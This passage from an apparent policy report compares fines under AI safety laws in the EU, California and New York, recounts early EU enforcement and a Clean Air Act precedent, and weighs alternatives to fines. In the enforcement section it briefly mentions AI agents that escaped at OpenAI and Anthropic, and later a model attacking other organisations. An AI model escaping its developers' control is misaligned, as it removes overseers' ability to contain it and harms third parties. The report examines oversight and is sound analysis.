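| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% to 0.015% of revenue |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, in about 26 minutes. California could count several violations, but the total would probably still be small. If the developer skipped a $40 million security upgrade, a state with a law like California's would need to prove 40 violations and win the maximum fine for each to cancel the saving, whereas under a law like the EU's, a 7% chance of the maximum fine would be enough.

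The EU's ceiling could also be too low. If skipping safety work let a company release a model early and earn an extra $1 billion in profit, it could pay the full $600 million and still be $400 million better off. However, even if the fine was small, a finding that the company broke a safety law could worry its customers and insurers and help people who sue it.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office the power to impose *periodic penalty payments*, according to Legal 500. These add up until a company complies, so they suit a missed deadline better than a single fine. The Office received this power along with its new responsibility for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model.

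### What regulators had done by December 2026

No regulator had publicly announced a fine under the EU, California, New York or Illinois AI safety laws by early December 2026. New York's law and the main duties in Illinois had not begun to apply, and South Korea was still in its grace period.

The European Commission has done the most. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, three weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late for the first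 requests because Borak had already reported them.

In some of the requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined its informal talks. So the Office had offered help first and turned to formal powers when some companies ignored the offer. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

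A request is only an early step. It must include a deadline for the answer and a warning of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, the Office may conduct its own evaluation of the model.

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

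On 2 December, the first day of the ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act.

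California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is the most serious American case, though it rests on older laws. It shows that a developer can face legal action even where a new safety law has gaps.

The Commission's record on online platforms suggests that fines could take years. Since April 2023 it has opened more than a dozen cases under the Digital Services Act and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The fines ranged from €120 million for X to €550 million for AliExpress. The Commission closed one case against Meta after the company promised changes. Critics call the Commission hesitant, while officials say their decisions must survive in court and that they want better services rather than fines for their own sake.

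A shortage of staff may also slow AI cases. Before the Office gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Each company they have to supervise can hire more than 40 lawyers.

### A deadline meant to force new technology

In December 1970 the US Congress used the Clean Air Act to order carmakers to cut two pollutants, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, by 90% in their 1975 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Congress knew that no production car could meet these limits, and set the deadline partly to make companies invent or perfect the technology. Anyone who sold a car that didn't comply faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

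The law also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant a carmaker a one-year extension if the company had tried in good faith to comply, the technology wasn't available, and the delay was in the public interest. The agency then had to set interim limits for that year.

Carmakers applied for a one-year extension in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused. They sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The judges worried that if he was wrong to think the technology would be ready, the government would probably relax the rules at the last minute rather than close a major carmaker, which would hurt whichever company had worked hardest to comply. Ruckelshaus granted the extension in April, and further delays followed.

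| Decision | New date for the 90% cut |
|---|---|
| Congress, December 1970 | 1975 models |
| EPA, April 1973 | 1976 models |
| Congress, June 1974 | 1977 models |
| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 models |
| Congress, August 1977 | 1980 models for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide |

Congress made the last change when carmakers were about to start building their 1978 models and had warned that they would have to stop production. The change also weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

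Although the law failed to meet its goals on schedule, most new American cars had a catalytic converter from the 1975 model year, which turns much of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. The interim limits for 1975 roughly halved what cars could emit, and California's were stricter, so carmakers had to install better equipment even though they had won more time.

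In a 2005 study of the episode, David Gerard and Lester Lave gave much of the credit to the EPA's willingness to enforce the law and to competition between carmakers. Honda had shown that a small car could meet the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for American carmakers to call those limits impossible. The EPA also required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, because lead ruins converters. Converters let engineers tune engines to use less fuel, which became valuable after the 1973 oil crisis.

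Basic catalytic converters had existed since the 1950s, so Congress was pushing companies to finish and mass-produce something that engineers already understood. Securing model weights is a similar problem, because banks and armies already know a good deal about guarding secrets. Proving that a very capable model will behave safely is much harder, since nobody knows how to do it yet. A strict deadline for that might lead to better research, or companies might respond by claiming more in their reports than the evidence supports.

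The $10,000 penalty per car was also too large to use. A company that sold a million non-compliant cars would have owed up to $10 billion, and Congress would clearly have stepped in before it had to pay. The interim limits were easier to enforce because carmakers could meet them.

### What can a regulator do besides fine a company?

A regulator can **publish the breach**. This costs little and doesn't interrupt anyone's service, so companies will believe the threat. It works best when customers can switch to a safer supplier. A developer has less to fear if its customers have built their products around its model, since they can't leave quickly. Publication may also be the main pressure available under a treaty. Finke expects damage to a country's reputation to be the main reason to comply with an AI agreement that lacks strong enforcement.

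**Loss of market access** is far more severe. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If hospitals and software firms already rely on the model, a sudden ban would harm them as well as the developer. It could also start a trade dispute, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg. A developer may therefore doubt that officials would impose a full ban for a missed deadline, even if they repeatedly threaten one.

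**A halt to deployment** is a more credible threat if it covers only unreleased models. Nobody depends on next year's model, so blocking its release hurts the company a lot but existing users very little. The Clean Air Act similarly applied to new cars and let people keep driving their old ones. In the weight-security example, the regulator could let the developer keep running its current model under tighter access controls but forbid it to train or release a stronger one until it meets the standard. OpenAI paused its own training twice in 2026, so a company can survive a temporary stop.

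The regulator could also switch off one dangerous function, such as help with cyberattacks, or stop the developer from signing new customers. These measures, like detaining one tanker instead of a whole fleet, are disruptive enough to put pressure on the developer but limited enough for the regulator to use.

**Loss of the extension** is a credible threat if the developer accepted the terms beforehand, but it achieves little if the only consequence is being officially late. The regulator could set a penalty when it grants the extra time and collect it if the developer misses a milestone. A developer that had agreed to pay $5 million for each month of delay would know in advance what missing the deadline would cost, and officials wouldn't have to start a new case each time.

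Some breaches are too dangerous for partial measures. If thieves are already inside a developer's network, or a model is attacking other organisations, the regulator may have to order a shutdown, however much that disrupts users. The threat of a shutdown is more believable if the regulator has prepared for one. Hospitals and other essential services could keep a second supplier, and developers could give customers a tested way to move their work. The regulator should require these preparations before the deadline, because by month 24 it will be too late to arrange them.
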